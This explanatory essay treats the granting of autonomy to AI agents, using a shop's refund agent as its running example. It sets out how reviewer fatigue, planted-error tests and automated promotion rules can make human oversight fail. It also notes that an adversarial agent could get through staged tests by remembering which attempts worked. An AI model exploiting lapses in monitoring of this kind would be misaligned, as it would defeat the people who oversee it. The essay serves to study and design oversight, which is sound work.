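The planner chooses actions and autonomy levels together to minimise the expected cost of the whole task, including people's time. Suppose asking for approval costs $5, and a refund costs $8 if staff process it by hand. If reviewers reject 10% of the agent's proposals and do those refunds themselves, asking costs $5 + 0.1 × $8 = $5.80 on average. If they reject half, asking costs $9, which is more than the $8 for manual processing, so the agent should hand over the refund at the start.

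The agent can't know how people will respond at a level it has never used, so it sometimes proposes trying a neighbouring level. If that level isn't on the allowed list, a person must agree first. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. In a follow-up paper, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), the planner likewise can't use any level that the list rules out.

In one experiment, a simulated robot delivered packages across a campus with crosswalks and coloured doors. The meaning of the colours differed between buildings, so the robot had to learn from feedback which doors it could open. At first it could cross roads or open doors only with approval or by leaving the action to a person, but it could travel unsupervised where there were no obstacles. This is how its actions were divided when it repeated the same delivery:

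| Delivery | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| 25th | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 100th | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| 150th | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

By its 150th delivery, after about 275 pieces of feedback, the robot was using the most efficient level of autonomy almost everywhere on its route. When the start and destination varied, it needed about 375 pieces. Unsupervised actions may have increased partly because the robot chose easier routes, since it could also learn to go around a car park instead of using a crosswalk with poor visibility.

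Basich and colleagues prove that such a system eventually finds the most efficient level if people's feedback is consistent and follows a stable pattern, every situation keeps coming up, and people are willing to permit each level along the way. If the agent can't perceive what people are reacting to, it may settle on a low level of autonomy. Their example is a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors and can't tell them apart, so correct feedback looks random to it. In the shop, such an agent would ask unnecessary questions but make few wrong payments.

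The greater danger is at the top level, where feedback stops. In another simulation, a self-driving car learned to pass obstacles unsupervised and from then on received no information from people. If the shop let its refund agent do this, the agent could not learn from its reviewers that the return policy had changed. *The Agentic Company OS* includes a level at which the agent acts alone but a person still checks a sample of its work.

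### How little a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers check 100 refunds carefully and find nothing to correct. If the agent's true error rate were 3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a record (0.97^100). So 100 clean cases rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the general formula for n clean cases:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

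| Clean cases | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong refunds in the next 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

How long a record the shop needs depends on what an error costs. Lijo calculates the error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile:

time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing one it finds)

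If a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error when there is one and ten minutes to fix it, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes, review is worth the time only when the error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. It takes 352 clean drafts to show that an agent's error rate is that low. A wrong $50 refund costs the shop only about as much as an hour of a reviewer's time, so the same formula gives 10%, and 29 clean refunds are enough.

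This arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones to come. A hundred coats returned after the same faulty delivery are closer to one case than to a hundred. Elapsed time is also a poor substitute for the number of cases. In an example from *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a team reconsiders an agent's autonomy after its software updates run for a quarter without incident. If there were 60 updates, the failure rate could still be almost 5%.

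A shop that checks the record repeatedly may promote a bad agent after a lucky window. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time has a 28% chance of getting at most one correction in a window of 50, which would meet a 2% limit. Over six windows, it has an 86% chance of meeting the limit at least once. The shop could reduce this risk by using larger windows or requiring several good ones in a row.

Rare, severe errors are the hardest to rule out. An agent that sends a customer's details to a thief once in 10,000 claims has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 claims without doing so, but a shop that handles 1,000 claims a day should expect it about every ten days. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how quickly a clean result loses value as the harm gets rarer. After 520 clean tests, the odds favouring a 0.5% rate of harm over a 1% rate increase about 14-fold,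 while the odds favouring 0.05% over 0.1% increase only 1.3-fold.

What an attacker learns from a failed attempt also matters. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must pass four stages to complete a dangerous task and fails all ten tests at each. If every later failure sends it back to the start, this record limits its chance of success to 1% over up to 169 attempts, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress, as a fraudster would by remembering which excuse got past the first question, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts.

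### When reviewers miss most of the errors

So far, the calculations have assumed that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only some, and never "correct" a refund that was right, then

true error rate = correction rate ÷ share of errors that reviewers catch

In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the shop's reviewers caught the same share of errors, a correction rate of 1% would imply a true error rate of 1% ÷ 0.136, or about 7%, and 100 refunds without a correction would be compatible with a true error rate as high as 22%. The 13.6% is only an illustration, since it comes from programmers approving shell commands, and the shop's reviewers could be much better or worse at judging refunds.

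A reviewer who tires can also make an agent appear to improve. If the agent's true error rate stays at 7% while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, as the testers' did between early and late prompts, the correction rate drops from 1.2% to 0.35%. The agent would then pass both of Weber and Taneja's tests of the correction rate, provided the limit was 0.35% or higher.

Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend monitoring whether reviewers are engaged, but their promotion formula has no term for it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that never overriding an agent known to make errors is a warning sign that a reviewer isn't checking its work.

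An agent's good record may make the next review worse. Lijo had an AI model check another model's briefs against company filings. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it actually did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment did not test people, but telling human reviewers that an agent is 99% accurate gives them a reason to check less, and the lower correction rate that follows will seem to confirm the claim.

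### Planted errors, second reviews and outcome checks

The shop can estimate how much its reviewers miss by planting refund proposals it knows are wrong. If reviewers catch 20 of 50, the catch rate is 40%, and a correction rate of 1% implies a true error rate of about 2.5%. With only 50 planted errors, uncertainty in the catch rate alone could plausibly put the true error rate anywhere from 1.9% to 3.6%. At six minutes a claim, the test takes five hours of reviewers' time, and the shop must make sure no planted refund can be paid out.

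Airports already do something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that inserts images of guns, bombs or knives into X-rays of luggage to measure screeners' performance and give them feedback. Planted targets can also help people find real ones, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students found 75.6% of rare letters when the task included planted ones and 68.0% when it didn't.

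But the planted targets only helped people find the kind of target that Becker and colleagues had planted. In an experiment with two targets, people got no better at finding the one that was never planted. If the shop plants only late returns, its reviewers may get better at catching late returns and still miss three $80 claims on one order. In two experiments, people also took about 6% to 8% longer to decide that no target was there.

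Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on answers from a database. The checks held back 70% to 100% of the planted errors, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself. If the same is true of people, a team that tests its reviewers with planted errors will overestimate how many errors they catch and underestimate its agent's error rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* offers a partial solution: have people judge real past cases with plenty of time, then measure how many of the same errors reviewers catch under a normal workload.

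If software decides which cases people see, the shop should test the software and the reviewers together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. At frontier AI companies, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so testing only the reviewers would leave out nearly all of that activity.

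A second reviewer provides another way to estimate how many errors were missed. Suppose two people independently check the same 200 refunds. The first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore caught half of the errors the first one found. If the second reviewer caught half of all the errors, there are about 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 in total. Together they found 16, so both missed about 4.

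This estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier research in which people searching the same images tended to miss the same targets. The second check of 200 refunds would also take another 20 hours.

Planted errors aren't clearly a better use of that time. Chen and Howe compared double reading with a single reading plus planted targets, at equal workloads. In their more realistic experiment, volunteers with planted targets found more simulated tumours but also raised more false alarms, so they were no better at telling whether a tumour was present. For the shop, a similar result would mean approving fewer bad refunds but refusing more honest customers.

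Outcome checks use later events instead of a reviewer's judgement. The warehouse can report whether the coat came back, and the bank can report a reversed charge. These checks require little work when the records already exist, but they can take weeks. They also miss overpayments that customers don't report, so the shop still needs to examine a random sample of apparently successful refunds.

### Should promotion be automatic?

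Software applies a promotion rule consistently, but people often don't. A busy manager may leave a good agent under review for months, which wastes reviewers' attention. Managers may also raise an agent's autonomy limit informally, much as users of coding agents widen permissions by clicking "don't ask again". Requiring a person to sign off on a promotion adds little protection if that person reads only a passing score.

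However, an automatic rule can give an agent more authority because of a measurement error. If reviewers stop paying attention, corrections fall and the software promotes the agent, so even fewer people check its work. A correction rate also doesn't show whether the shop has enough staff to audit the agent's work at the new level, or who will answer for a serious mistake.

Automatic promotion is harder to justify for payments. The software should gather the evidence and propose the change, and a named person should review the planted-error results and a few of the agent's worst cases before deciding. A new level can also start with a cap, as in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), where less trusted agents face limits on transaction value. Automatic promotion seems reasonable for work such as drafting internal summaries, where mistakes do little harm and someone will soon notice them.

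Automatic demotion is easier to defend than automatic promotion, because a mistaken demotion mostly wastes staff time while a mistaken promotion lets errors through. It still needs a sensible threshold. An agent with a steady 1% correction rate has about an 8% chance of getting three or more corrections in a window of 100. If the shop demotes it whenever the rate in a window exceeds 2%, it has a 63% chance of at least one demotion in twelve windows, even though its underlying correction rate hasn't changed.

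Lowering an agent's autonomy can also overwhelm reviewers, for example if 300 small refunds a day suddenly need one person's approval. The shop should lower autonomy only for the kind of task that prompted the change and decide in advance who will do the extra reviews.

### When the record no longer applies

Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, recommends giving every grant of autonomy an expiry date and listing the events that would prompt an earlier review. Replacing the model is the clearest example, because the record comes from the old model. The new one may be more accurate on average but worse at warranty disputes, or may ask for help less often. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, reruns a fixed set of tests after such changes and automatically demotes the agent if an upgrade makes a key measure worse.

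When an agent gets a new tool, its mistakes can have different consequences. An agent that has only paid refunds to the original card has no record of changing bank details, even if it has handled 10,000 refunds perfectly. If the shop starts selling to businesses, the agent will meet trade discounts and invoices that its old cases never included. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which scores how far agents should trust one another, never carries a score from one domain to another. If an agent stops working in a domain, its score there also moves half the remaining distance back to neutral every 30 days.

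When something changes, the shop can keep some of what it has learned. It can run a new model on past claims and require approval again only for the affected tasks until a new record builds up. A small edit to one written rule might need only a test on the claims that the rule covers. If the shop started over after every saved correction, an agent that learned from its reviewers could never gain more autonomy.

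Raising the limit can change what customers claim. The shop's record for refunds between $100 and $150 comes from a time when a person checked every one, which may have discouraged fraud. Once customers discover that the agent approves refunds up to $150 without review, some may start claiming $149. For the first few months, the shop should review a larger random sample of these refunds before paying them.
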